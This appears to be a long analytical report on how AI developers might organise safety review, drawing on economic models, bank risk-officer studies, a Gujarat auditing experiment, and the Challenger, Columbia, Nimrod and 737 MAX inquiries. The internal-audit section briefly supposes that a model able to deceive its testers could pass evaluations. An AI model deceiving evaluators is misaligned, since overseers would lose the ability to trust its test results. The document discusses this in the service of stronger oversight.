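A manager can neglect safety without wanting to hide anything. Anyone can check whether he met a launch date, but nobody can measure well how thoroughly he searched for unknown dangers. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models jobs that combine such tasks and finds that the more strongly an employer rewards the measurable task, the more effort the employee takes away from the other.

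Suppose the manager decides how a reviewer spends a 40-hour week. Each hour spent clearing the current release for launch is worth one point to the company and earns him one point of credit. Each of the first ten hours spent looking for new dangers is worth three points to the company but earns him only 0.2, because his superiors rarely see the benefit. Ten hours of searching would therefore raise the company's total from 40 points to 60 but lower his credit from 40 to 32. He will be tempted to cancel the search. If the credit for clearing releases doubled, allowing the search would lose him 18 points instead of 8.

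This is why a fixed wage can make sense even when good measures of output exist. A developer that wants thorough reviews shouldn't pay its reviewers a launch bonus. But a fixed wage won't help much if a manager with a launch bonus decides how the reviewers spend their time.

The employer can also give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. A merger gives one manager both kinds of work. That may still make sense if the manager's superiors are unusually good at judging safety work, or if they pay him the same whether the model launches in March or May.

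### Arguing both sides

A developer can ask one person to collect the evidence both for and against a release, or assign each side to a different person. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic reason to use two people, as courts do.

Suppose a developer releases a model to a few trusted customers by default. Strong evidence of safety leads to a full release, and strong evidence of danger leads to a hold. If the developer finds both or neither, it goes ahead with the limited release. A search for either kind of evidence has a 50% chance of success and costs the analyst effort worth $10,000. The executives can't see how hard anyone searched, so they can base pay only on the decision.

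An analyst who searches on one side has a 50% chance of changing the decision. If she searches on both sides, the chance is still 50%, because the decision changes only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search costs her another $10,000 and gains her nothing. No set of payments tied to the final decision would make it worthwhile for her to search on both sides.

Using two people solves the problem. One gets $40,000 if there is a full release, and the other gets the same amount if there is a hold. When both search, each has a 25% chance of being paid, so the expected payment of $10,000 just covers each person's effort.

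Few developers would want to pay reviewers for stopping launches, and for good reason, since reviewers with that incentive would leave out whatever weakened their case. A more modest and useful arrangement is for the release team to argue for release, the reviewers to look for reasons against it, and someone above both to decide. If both teams report to the same manager below the chief executive, that manager hears the argument and may pass up only a conclusion. The executives then don't learn that the teams disagreed or how close the decision was.

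### Evidence from banks

These models show that a reporting line could matter. Much of the evidence on whether it does in practice, and how much, comes from banks, because they employ risk officers to restrain traders who earn bonuses for taking risks.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009, using six measures. Four were whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience and whether it met more often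 than average.

Ellul and Yerramilli then looked at tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares during the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis had 10.64% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the difference ranged from 5.4% to 13.2%, depending on how they adjusted for other differences between banks. The average bank lost 4.7% on its worst days, so an improvement of that size would be useful but modest, reducing the loss to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

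The result may not be causal. A bank's caution might lead it both to make safer loans and to give its risk officer more power. The aftermath of the 1998 Russian financial crisis fits this explanation, because the banks with the biggest losses didn't strengthen their risk management more than others did. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed the problem by comparing each bank with itself in other years, and the association remained. They still thought it very hard to separate the effect of risk management from changes in a bank's appetite for risk. The pay data are also incomplete, because companies had to disclose only their five highest salaries. In about four fifths of cases, Ellul and Yerramilli had to estimate the risk officer's pay or use another executive's instead.

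The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave researchers a better test by requiring banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and Haubrich) compared changes in risk at banks that had to adopt these arrangements with changes at other banks, and also compared banks just above and just below the thresholds. It found no evidence that either the committee or the officer changed a bank's risk. An earlier version, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), reported strong evidence that risk fell after the law passed, but not because of these two requirements.

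This is serious evidence against the idea that appointing a risk officer makes a company safer. It is weaker evidence on whether giving the officer real power does. A bank that hires a risk officer only because it has to can ignore the officer. All the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample already had a risk officer by 2008, so the law may have changed little at the largest of them. In a summary of the research, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) also noted that too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to run the threshold comparison for risk officers.

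Neither group isolated the effect of the reporting line. Ellul and Yerramilli's score covers the risk officer's rank and pay but not whom the officer reports to, so a bank could score well even if its risk officer answered to the head of trading. The bank studies give AI developers tentative support for making the head of review senior and well paid, and a reason not to create the post for show. The favourable result might not fully apply to them, though. A bank's shareholders bear much of the loss when its bets go wrong, which gives its executives a reason to listen to the risk officer, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on strangers.

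### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest causal evidence on the effects of who controls a checker comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Plants with high pollution potential had to choose and pay an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

Formal safeguards required auditors to renew their certificates every two years and limited them to three years in a row at the same plant. Auditors could also lose their certificates for false reports. But the average plant paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

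Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system, in which a lottery chose each plant's auditor and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' more closely.

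Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced such reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants responded by reducing their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported more honestly on plants that did not choose or pay them. This weakens any defense of a merger that relies on the integrity of the developer's staff.

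Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argued that the parts depend on each other. For example, repeat measurements do little if a plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and higher pay does little if nobody checks the work. A developer that copied only the separate reporting line might get much less than an 80% improvement.

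The experiment also concerned outside auditors, not employees, and they were backed by a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the danger of an AI model. A developer could still copy much of the experiment's design. It could pay for reviews from a budget that the release manager doesn't control, have someone other than that manager assign reviewers to models, and have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning.

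### Internal audit for AI developers

Someone needs to check that the company follows all these arrangements. Schuett proposes giving that job to internal auditors who report to the board.

Auditors could find weaknesses in the developer's risk management. A developer may never have tested for some dangerous ability, or its laboratory tests may be a poor guide to how people will use the model. Most tests also record only what a model does, so a model that could deceive its testers might pass. Auditors could examine how the company decides which tests to run, and check how far the tests can be trusted by trying to predict later results from early ones. They could also hire outside hackers to probe the company's security.

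Auditors would give the board a source of information other than the executives. Schuett cites OpenAI as a cautionary example. Its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett doesn't claim that auditors would have changed the outcome, and he warns that many details were not public.

Worried employees could also go to the auditors. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may be unable to explain why without revealing how to misuse it. An internal auditor can hear the details without a leak and report them to the board. Schuett acknowledges that this isn't typical work for internal audit.

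Schuett concedes that auditors annoy people and slow them down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, which might have added weeks or months. Because managers can still influence auditors informally, he wants outside assessors as well. He also concedes that few people know both auditing and AI, so developers would have to train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing.

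Schuett concludes that these limits don't outweigh the benefits. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the limits or the benefits at an AI developer, and he leaves that research until a developer sets up an audit function. His case rests mainly on what auditors do in other industries, so it supports trying internal audit more strongly than relying on it.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) took up the practical questions Schuett had left open. They found little evidence that existing outside checks covered a developer's overall governance or its compliance with its own safety framework.

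The most useful distinction Gomez and colleagues make is between auditing a model, the systems around it, and the decisions about it. Testing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive, delays releases and goes out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditing systems means checking, for instance, who can copy an unreleased model and whether anyone would notice. Auditing decisions means checking whether the right people approved a release and whether warnings reached the board. Gomez and colleagues judge this kind to be the cheapest, the least disruptive and the slowest to go out of date. They did not measure these differences, but their ratings suggest that Schuett's worry about delay applies mainly to auditors who retest models.

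Outside auditors have fewer ties to management, but giving them technical information increases the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and gives each of them only the access the job requires. They also cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit could arrive three releases too late. They suggest auditing different subjects on different schedules, so that auditors could check fast-changing safeguards more often than the rules for board approval.

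### Designs between separation and merger

A developer can seat reviewers with the engineers, as it would after a merger, but have them report to a separate head of review. The release manager can then no longer offer them promotions or reject their test plans. NASA's technical authority and Boeing's delegated certification unit are well-known attempts to place safety judgements close to the engineers. The weakness of this arrangement is that reviewers who eat lunch with the team every day won't want to disrupt its work. The head of review can move reviewers between teams periodically, though this sacrifices some of their knowledge, and should write their appraisals without asking the release manager whether they were helpful.

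A second reporting line, to the board, makes it harder to bury a finding. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* explains that American rules require the chief risk officer of a large bank to report directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. In the earlier example, the reviewer stays quiet when the chance of discovery is 10%, but she would report if it rose above 15%. A board that regularly meets the head of review without the executives present could plausibly raise the chance that far. But if the chief executive still sets the head's pay and can dismiss her without the board's approval, she may tell the board only what he would accept.

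A developer can also give reviewers the power to stop work by letting them place a hold that lasts until a named body signs to lift it. The release manager shouldn't belong to that body. The hold shouldn't expire automatically, because otherwise executives could overrule it by waiting.

False alarms can delay safe releases. If each day of delay costs $1 million, as in the earlier example, and the body takes three days to decide, a hold costs $3 million. That is worth paying for a defect that would do $1 billion of damage if the hold has more than a 0.3% chance of preventing the damage, but for a defect that would do $10 million of damage, the chance has to exceed 30%. This power, like separate review itself, is therefore best kept for releases that could do severe or irreversible harm.

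| Design | Reporting line | Budget | Access to information | Power to stop work | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers sit with engineers but have a separate head | Separate from the release manager | Protected if the head controls it | Usually better than in a distant team | None | Against the release manager, but not the chief executive |
| Head of review also reports to the board | Shared between the board and the chief executive | Protected only if the board approves it | No better for reviewers, but the board hears more | None | Only if the board must approve a dismissal |
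| Only a named body can lift a hold | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Yes | Unchanged |

The designs work best together. The power to place a hold is of little use to a reviewer whose manager will hold it against her at her next appraisal, and reviewers with a line to the board will have little to report if nobody runs the tests that would reveal a problem. A developer that can make only one change should probably start with the separate head of safety review, since holds and board reports both depend on what reviewers find and are willing to write down. The head alone can then report to the board, so directors don't receive reports from every reviewer.

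Executives could still pressure the body that lifts holds, or launch without waiting for it. Internal auditors can't place a hold themselves without giving up some of their independence, but they can check the record afterwards to see who lifted each hold, what reasons that person gave and whether the model was launched before that person signed. This is an audit of decisions, so it requires no new tests of the model and needn't delay a launch.

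## What accident investigations found when safety review was cut or merged

Economic models can explain why a reviewer might keep quiet, but accident investigators can sometimes show how a real defect got past a weakened review, because they can question the people involved and read the memos those people wrote at the time. The losses of two American space shuttles and a British military aircraft are among the best-documented cases. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners led to a different kind of inquiry, into how reviewers fared after Boeing moved them away from the engineers they checked.

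### Challenger and the absent safety staff

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The evening before the launch, managers at NASA's Marshall centre had held a teleconference with Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, and nobody thought to invite a safety representative. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) called one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program" because, after many hours of testimony, its members realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

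The safety staff were supposed to look for hazards, list the parts whose failure could kill the crew, and make sure that problems were recorded and tracked. At Marshall, their head reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the shuttle's hardware. At the Kennedy centre, which prepared shuttles for launch, most safety offices reported to the supervisors of that work. NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety but a staff of only 20. Two of them worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth.

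NASA had declared the shuttle operational in late 1982, after its test flights. Managers apparently believed that routine flights needed less safety work, so the safety staff at Marshall shrank while the number of flights grew. The Commission called this reasoning faulty. More flights produced more unexpected events, and somebody had to understand each one before the next launch.

NASA also lost its Crew Safety Panel, which had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 and brought engineers, managers and astronauts together to discuss hazards. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it with another panel that took over neither its members nor its duties, so the merger effectively abolished it.

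Another change came from the safety staff themselves. Until 1983, project offices such as Marshall's had to report nearly all problems and trends to the shuttle programme's managers at the Johnson centre. That year, Johnson's director of safety proposed limiting the reports to parts that several projects shared or that connected one project's hardware to another's. He later explained that he wanted to streamline requirements that were no longer productive, and he may well have been trying to clear away safety clutter. But none of Marshall's monthly problem reports from 1984 and 1985 went to the programme's managers.

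Those managers were therefore unlikely to notice what was happening to the booster joints. The rubber seals in the joint that later failed were damaged on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth onwards. NASA had meanwhile doubled the air pressure it used to test these joints for leaks, and the higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the putty that protected the seals. In 1985 Jesse Moore, the headquarters official in charge of space flight, heard that higher test pressure would reduce damage to a similar joint. Apparently nobody told him that NASA had already used the higher pressure on four of those joints and that all four had been damaged. Much of the paperwork also listed the joint that later failed as having a working backup seal, although NASA had stopped classifying it that way in 1982.

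Marshall's head of quality assurance told the Commission that, properly assembled, the data "just jumps off the page at you", though hindsight probably makes the pattern look more obvious. The Commission's figures imply that one of the first nine flights had damage, compared with at least eight of the next fifteen, the last before Challenger's final flight. If nine damaged flights had been spread at random among those 24, there would have been about a 5% chance of one or none falling in the first nine. This evidence is suggestive rather than overwhelming, but it was a good reason to ask what had changed around the tenth flight. Nobody on the safety staff had done the count. The Commission concluded only that a properly working safety programme might have prevented the accident.

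NASA also had a more independent check, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress established after a 1967 fire killed three Apollo astronauts. Most of its members could come from outside the agency. By 1974 the panel had chosen to look more broadly at how NASA managed its programmes. The Presidential Commission found no sign that it ever examined the design of the booster joint, so its independence did little to help catch the defect. The Commission wanted a strong central safety authority and, below it, a working panel devoted only to shuttle flight safety.

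### Columbia and the silent safety staff

NASA did create a central safety office. By February 1988 it had an associate administrator for safety, George Rodney, whose name appears at the front of NASA's *Lessons Learned From Challenger* (1988). The office still existed on 1 February 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven more astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing.

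Foam had struck shuttles many times before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) concluded in 2003 that people throughout the organisation had come to accept these strikes without sufficient engineering justification, and that the silence of the programme's safety staff had undermined oversight. Safety staff had been absent from the decisive meeting in 1986, but in 2003 they attended meetings about the foam strike and did little to challenge the managers who thought it harmless.

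NASA's headquarters safety office had a senior head and was independent on the organisation chart, but it did not command the safety staff at the space centres, who got much of their funding from the programmes they checked. Warwick, reporting on the Board's findings for FlightGlobal, noted that the shuttle's budget and workforce had also shrunk by 40% in the 1990s.

The Board's main organisational recommendation was an independent technical authority. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, explained the principle to reporters: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would set technical standards and be the only body able to grant waivers, which allow a shuttle to fly even though something doesn't meet a standard. It would also verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch, and headquarters would fund it directly.

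The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. That power might have done more to prevent the accident than the right to refuse a launch. Once managers regarded foam strikes as normal, they no longer had to treat each one as a reason to stop flying. An AI developer makes a similar decision when a model behaves strangely in a test. If the release team can classify the result as a quirk of the test, the reviewers may never consider whether to hold the release.

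The Board also wanted a separate safety organisation with line authority over safety staff at every level. NASA had not fully carried out this part of the 1986 advice.

### How NASA built a technical authority and then moved it

By early 2005 NASA had made its chief engineer the independent technical authority. He gave warrants to senior engineers, each of whom had the final say on standards and waivers for one system, such as the shuttle's main engines, or one technical discipline. Their funding did not come from the programmes.

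Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues studied this design in a 2005 computer simulation. Their model linked the authority's credibility, workload and resources to launch pressure and the level of risk, so that a change in any of these could affect the others and eventually feed back on itself. They ran the model many times with different assumptions. In most runs, the authority kept risk low for a long period. In the others, it gained influence quickly and then lost it, and risk rose sharply.

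Even in the successful runs, the authority slowly became less effective, although nothing was wrong with its design. This happened because, after years without an accident, managers in the model came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources to more urgent work.

Leveson and her colleagues also looked for early signs of trouble. The backlog of problems awaiting investigation grew sooner than the number of waivers, which rose noticeably only when risk was already climbing. A developer could easily keep a similar count of unexplained test results.

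The simulation can't prove that success leads to cuts, because its builders put that possibility into the model. They also wrote after Columbia, so the model isn't independent of the history it seems to explain. But the simulated decline closely resembles what NASA did in the early 1980s, when a few successful test flights persuaded managers that they needed fewer safety staff. The Columbia board expected something similar. According to Warwick, it had "no confidence" that the shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years on renewed vigilance alone.

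NASA replaced its separate network of warrant holders before anyone could see how well it would work over time. Michael Griffin became administrator in April 2005 and made the change within about a year. Technical authority now passed from the administrator through the chief engineer to the directors of the space centres and their engineering departments, which also supplied engineers to the programmes. Griffin thought the earlier arrangement had confused the lines of responsibility. He wanted the engineering departments, which had most of the staff and knowledge, to provide the check on the programmes.

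This brought the authority closer to the programmes without putting it under their managers, much like the design in which reviewers sit with engineers but report to a separate head. By 2007 NASA had three such technical authorities, for engineering, safety and crew health. Each could take a disagreement up its own chain of command, as far as the administrator. But an objection did not automatically stop work, because the rules let a programme manager proceed at his own risk while the disagreement was being settled, provided that he informed the level above.

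In June 2006, a disagreement over whether to launch the shuttle Discovery tested the new arrangement. The chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded their opposition, because foam might again break off the tank. Griffin overruled them. Neither appealed, partly because the crew could have sheltered in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, which is only weak evidence that Griffin was right. The important difference from 2003 is that two senior people objected on the record and Griffin overruled them under his own name.

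### Nimrod and the vanishing inspectors

In the British case, the review function disappeared through a series of changes that each had a respectable purpose, so its loss is harder to see on an organisation chart. Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel reaching a hot air duct. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the official inquiry's report (Haddon-Cave, 2009), examines what had happened to the people responsible for keeping the aircraft safe.

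In the 1990s the air force had a chief engineer who reported to its governing board on whether each type of aircraft was fit to fly. A team of five officers audited the groups that managed the aircraft. The chief engineer also held regular reviews where he personally questioned the senior officers responsible for each type. One official recalled that "you would get skinned alive" if you didn't know the state of your fleet. Separately, an Inspectorate of Flight Safety visited bases, and its head flew with the crews.

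In July 1998 a team from the inspectorate warned that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer working aircraft. The notes of a meeting two months later describe the team's concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

A defence review that year started a long series of reorganisations, largely to save money. In April 2000 the Ministry of Defence merged the logistics commands of the army, navy and air force. The head of the new organisation set a target of cutting costs by 20% within about five years. The ministry gave much more freedom to around 100 project teams, each responsible for particular equipment throughout its life, and removed layers of management that had checked their work.

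The post of chief engineer was abolished in 2000. His reviews stopped, and full audits became rare because some people regarded them as an imposition that added no value. The audits that continued tended to check whether teams had followed procedures. In 2002 the ministry merged the inspectorate into a new safety centre for all three services. The centre could audit only the headquarters of each command, so it had no authority to inspect bases as the inspectorate had done. The air force then reduced its own flight safety staff. Haddon-Cave presumed it did so because it mistakenly believed the centre had taken over the inspectorate's work.

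As with the Crew Safety Panel, a successor existed, so people had reason to think that somebody was still doing the job. A duty-by-duty safety assessment of the reorganisation could have exposed the gap. A working group did consider in 1999 how the ministry should reorganise safety, but the group had little or no expertise in airworthiness, and the ministry never created the central safety authority that the group recommended.

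The changes contributed to the accident through the Nimrod's safety case, a document meant to identify the aircraft's hazards and show that they were under control. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the ministry's Nimrod project team prepared it in the early 2000s, but they missed the danger that destroyed XV230. George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquiry that he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the level of oversight above him. Haddon-Cave found that the demands for savings and reorganisation had distracted Baber and a colleague, who gave the safety case too little attention. He said this partly explained their failures but did not excuse them.

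The project team had an outside reviewer, but this did not replace the chief engineer's questioning. According to the report, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the safety case, which was still "riddled with errors".

Haddon-Cave thought that reform of military purchasing was long overdue. But he argued that project teams naturally concentrate on time and cost, so an organisation that gives them more freedom needs stronger audits, and the ministry had weakened its audits instead. If he is right, a developer that moves safety specialists into its product teams should increase outside checks on those teams, even though the move may seem to make such checks less necessary.

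His language was sometimes heated. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* quotes him saying that savings were pursued with a ruthless, "if not 'Stalinistic', efficiency". But much of his evidence predates the fire, so it was not written with hindsight. The merged organisation's 2003 business plan listed twelve main risks, and none concerned safety. In January 2005 the ministry's own safety centre reported that people saw the system for keeping aircraft safe as "seemingly dysfunctional".

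When the decline began is more open to dispute. The self-published *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* accuses Haddon-Cave of blaming the wrong people. It claims that the 20% savings target had little or no effect on airworthiness, and that the serious damage came from three consecutive 28% cuts to the airworthiness budget from 1991, under one of the chief engineers Haddon-Cave praised. Together, those cuts would have removed about 63% of the budget. This is one critic's account and needs independent confirmation. If it is correct, the chief engineer lost most of the airworthiness budget while his post still existed, and abolishing the post only completed a decline that was already well advanced.

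The inquiry recommended an independent airworthiness authority. According to UK MAA (2014), ministers accepted 80 of its 84 recommendations, and the Military Aviation Authority began work on 1 April 2010. Ministers rejected a proposal that the authority should also take over releasing aircraft to service. The MAA External Audit Panel later found that people with safety duties understood the authority's role and recognised its independence. This finding is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that fewer aircraft have crashed because of the authority.

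### Boeing after the 737 MAX

American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, to delegate some of that work to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing's unit for this purpose has more than 1,000 members, who approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts. They represent the FAA when they do this work and must act independently of Boeing, but Boeing pays them.

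Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor readings. In 2019, an international group of aviation regulators reported signs of undue pressure on members of Boeing's unit during the certification of the MAX. This raises concerns about the members' independence, but it doesn't prove that better-protected members would have caught the software problem.

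In 2021 Boeing restructured the unit's management to separate it from the design engineers and business units. Congress had already ordered an independent review, which produced the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* in 2024. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven staff surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. It concluded that the new structure was better and gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. But managers could still affect unit members' pay and their place in the order of layoffs.

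Some engineers in the unit still reported to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with the new ones, despite what the panel called the "on paper" change. The written procedures still described the old structure. An engineer's company supervisor, who had power over her pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA. Some members said their assignments had changed, without their asking, after they raised concerns about interference. Boeing had no measurements of whether its reforms were working.

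The outside regulator was not always dependable either. FAA employees described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit's member and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. A reviewer's power to withhold approval has little effect if the company can settle the matter with someone above her.

The FAA panel also found that separation caused problems. Some engineers hesitated to discuss compliance with unit members because a heated argument could look like interference. In some parts of the company, members couldn't exchange information openly with designers early in a project, and the panel thought this might be harming the engineering. Supporters of integration predict these problems. The panel recommended that Boeing clarify how members could advise and mentor designers without compromising their independence, but it did not suggest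 moving them back.

Boeing had also dispersed its specialists in human factors, the study of how people use machines. They had worked closely with pilots and engineers around Seattle when Boeing designed the 757 and 767, but reorganisation, decentralisation and staff cuts later eroded their influence. By the time of the review, Boeing was trying to rebuild the group. Their loss of influence may have mattered for the MAX, because Boeing had relied on assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond to a malfunction. But Congress had not asked the panel to investigate the crashes, so the panel's report doesn't establish a connection.

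The panel's evidence has other weaknesses. It consists largely of interviews, some with employees whom Boeing's lawyers had briefed first. No similar study of the unit existed before 2021, so the finding that retaliation had become harder is an expert judgement rather than a measured change. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) nonetheless accepted all 53 recommendations. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, a senator said that interference was still occurring and noted that the FAA had cut Boeing's deadline for an action plan from six months to 90 days.

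### How much accident reports can prove

Investigators are good at tracing how a warning failed to reach the right person. The distribution lists for Marshall's problem reports are strong evidence because nobody could have changed their meaning after the accident. It is much harder to know what would have happened if the right person had received those reports. NASA's managers might have read about the damaged seals and launched anyway, as they had before when they knew about some of the damage.

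Investigators also choose how far back to look. *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* reprints the board's complaint that inquiries too often blame only the last step in a complex process. The complaint was reasonable, since blaming the manager who misjudged the foam would have left the surrounding conditions unchanged. But large organisations reorganise often, so investigators who look back ten years will almost certainly find some change to the safety staff. They then have to show how that change contributed to the accident, as the Presidential Commission did with the missing problem reports. The 40% cut at NASA in the 1990s is weaker evidence. It reduced the whole shuttle workforce, so it can't by itself show what effect losing safety staff had.

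In all these cases, launch schedules and savings targets put pressure on the engineers as well as the reviewers, so the engineers were probably making more mistakes just as the reviewers became less able to catch them. An accident report can't separate the two effects. The distinction may hardly matter for a company deciding whether to cut its review function under similar pressure, because it would be weakening the check when its engineers most needed one. It matters more for a company that merges two teams in a quiet year without cutting staff, and these accidents provide little evidence about that situation.

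The biggest limitation of this evidence is that it comes only from accidents. NASA, the Ministry of Defence and other organisations must have merged or closed many safety offices without any harm, and nobody wrote a report about those. Before each of the two shuttle losses and the Nimrod fire, managers had cut or reorganised safety review within the previous decade or so. If 80% of similar organisations did this in any ten-year period and it had no effect on safety, three accidents chosen at random would all follow such a change about half the time. If only 30% did, the figure would be about 3%, and the pattern would be much harder to attribute to chance. Nobody knows the true percentage. These three accidents were also not chosen at random, since people who write about safety review remember them partly because of the reorganisations.

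NASA lost one shuttle when it had no central safety office and another when it had one, which allows a rough comparison. Two accidents are too few to show whether the office reduced the risk, and it may have prevented others that nobody knows about. The second loss does show that having a separate office doesn't guarantee safety. To estimate how dangerous it is to close or merge such an office, researchers would need a list of reorganisations drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out.

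## When regulated industries allow review functions to be combined

Without such a list, regulators have had to decide which review functions a company may combine and what it must do before it removes the head of one. Written rules or guidance cover this for banks, insurers, drug makers and makers of safety-critical equipment. A rule is weaker evidence than an experiment because it reflects what regulators consider prudent, not what they have measured. The American bank studies suggested, for example, that making a company appoint a risk officer may not make it safer. But the people who write rules have to specify which combinations they will accept, so the rules are more precise than most arguments about reorganisation.

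Regulators often let a small company put two groups of reviewers under one head, but they are much less willing to let reviewers report to the manager whose work they check. This makes it harder for an AI developer to defend a merger by citing banking practice.

### What a bank may combine

A bank's three control functions are risk management, compliance (which checks that the bank obeys the law) and internal audit. The first two make up its second line. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, publishes guidelines that national authorities adapt to their own law. The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes more detailed guidelines for the European Union.

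The EBA's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) proposed a test for banks that want another senior person to serve as head of risk or compliance. The bank would have to show that the nature, scale and complexity of its activities "do not justify appointing a specific person", check for and address any conflicts of interest, and document its decision. The existing guidelines simply allowed banks to combine risk management and compliance, taking account of their size and complexity.

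The draft makes no such exception for internal audit, which "must not be combined with another internal control function". The older wording was "should not". The Basel Committee's guidelines on compliance, *Compliance functions* (2026), require compliance and audit to be separate so that somebody independent reviews the compliance staff. A bank that combines risk and compliance loses one check on its business units, but its auditors can still check whether the combined team is doing its job. If audit joined that team too, nobody inside the bank could check the team's work. Separate guidelines from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, also require audit to be "independent of the audited activities".

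The Basel Committee is almost as strict about the chief risk officer. Under its *Corporate governance* (2026), the chief financial officer, the chief operating officer and other senior managers should not also hold that post. A chief financial officer who did would have to challenge her own plans for raising revenue. The Committee makes an exception where a double role is unavoidable, for instance because a small bank has too few people. Even then, the two roles must be compatible and "should not weaken checks and balances within the bank". Its example of an acceptable double role is a chief risk officer who also takes the lead on one kind of risk.

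Bahrain's central bank allows one person to head both compliance and risk "if the size and nature of the bank justifies a single function" (*HC-6.4.17*, 2019). Small branches of foreign banks and banks with limited operations qualify.

A bank's size matters for two reasons. A bank with 60 employees may not have enough work for two heads of review, and one experienced full-time reviewer may well catch more than two part-time ones. A small bank's failure also usually hurts fewer people. These reasons apply together often enough in banking to make size a reasonable guide, but an AI developer with 80 employees could publish the weights of a model that helps people make weapons. Its size would be a good reason to have a small review team, but a poor excuse for denying that team independence. Besides size, the Basel Committee lists complexity, economic significance and risk profile, and an AI developer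 should care most about risk profile.

### Reviewers who work inside business units

The EBA draft sets four conditions for calling a control function independent. The function's staff must not carry out the activities they monitor, and the function must be organisationally separate from those activities. Staff pay must not depend on how well those activities perform. Finally, the head of the function "should not be subordinate to a person who has responsibility for managing the activities" that it checks. A developer of any size would fail this last condition if it put its head of safety review under the executive in charge of model releases.

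Staff can be independent in this sense and still work closely with the business. The EBA wants risk staff to interact with the business units they control. The Basel Committee says a cooperative relationship helps compliance staff find risks early, and it lets them work in a business unit and report to that unit's manager, provided that they also report to the head of compliance on compliance matters. This is the most permissive rule in banking for the kind of change that AI developers make, but it still requires a separate head of compliance who has no direct responsibility for a business line.

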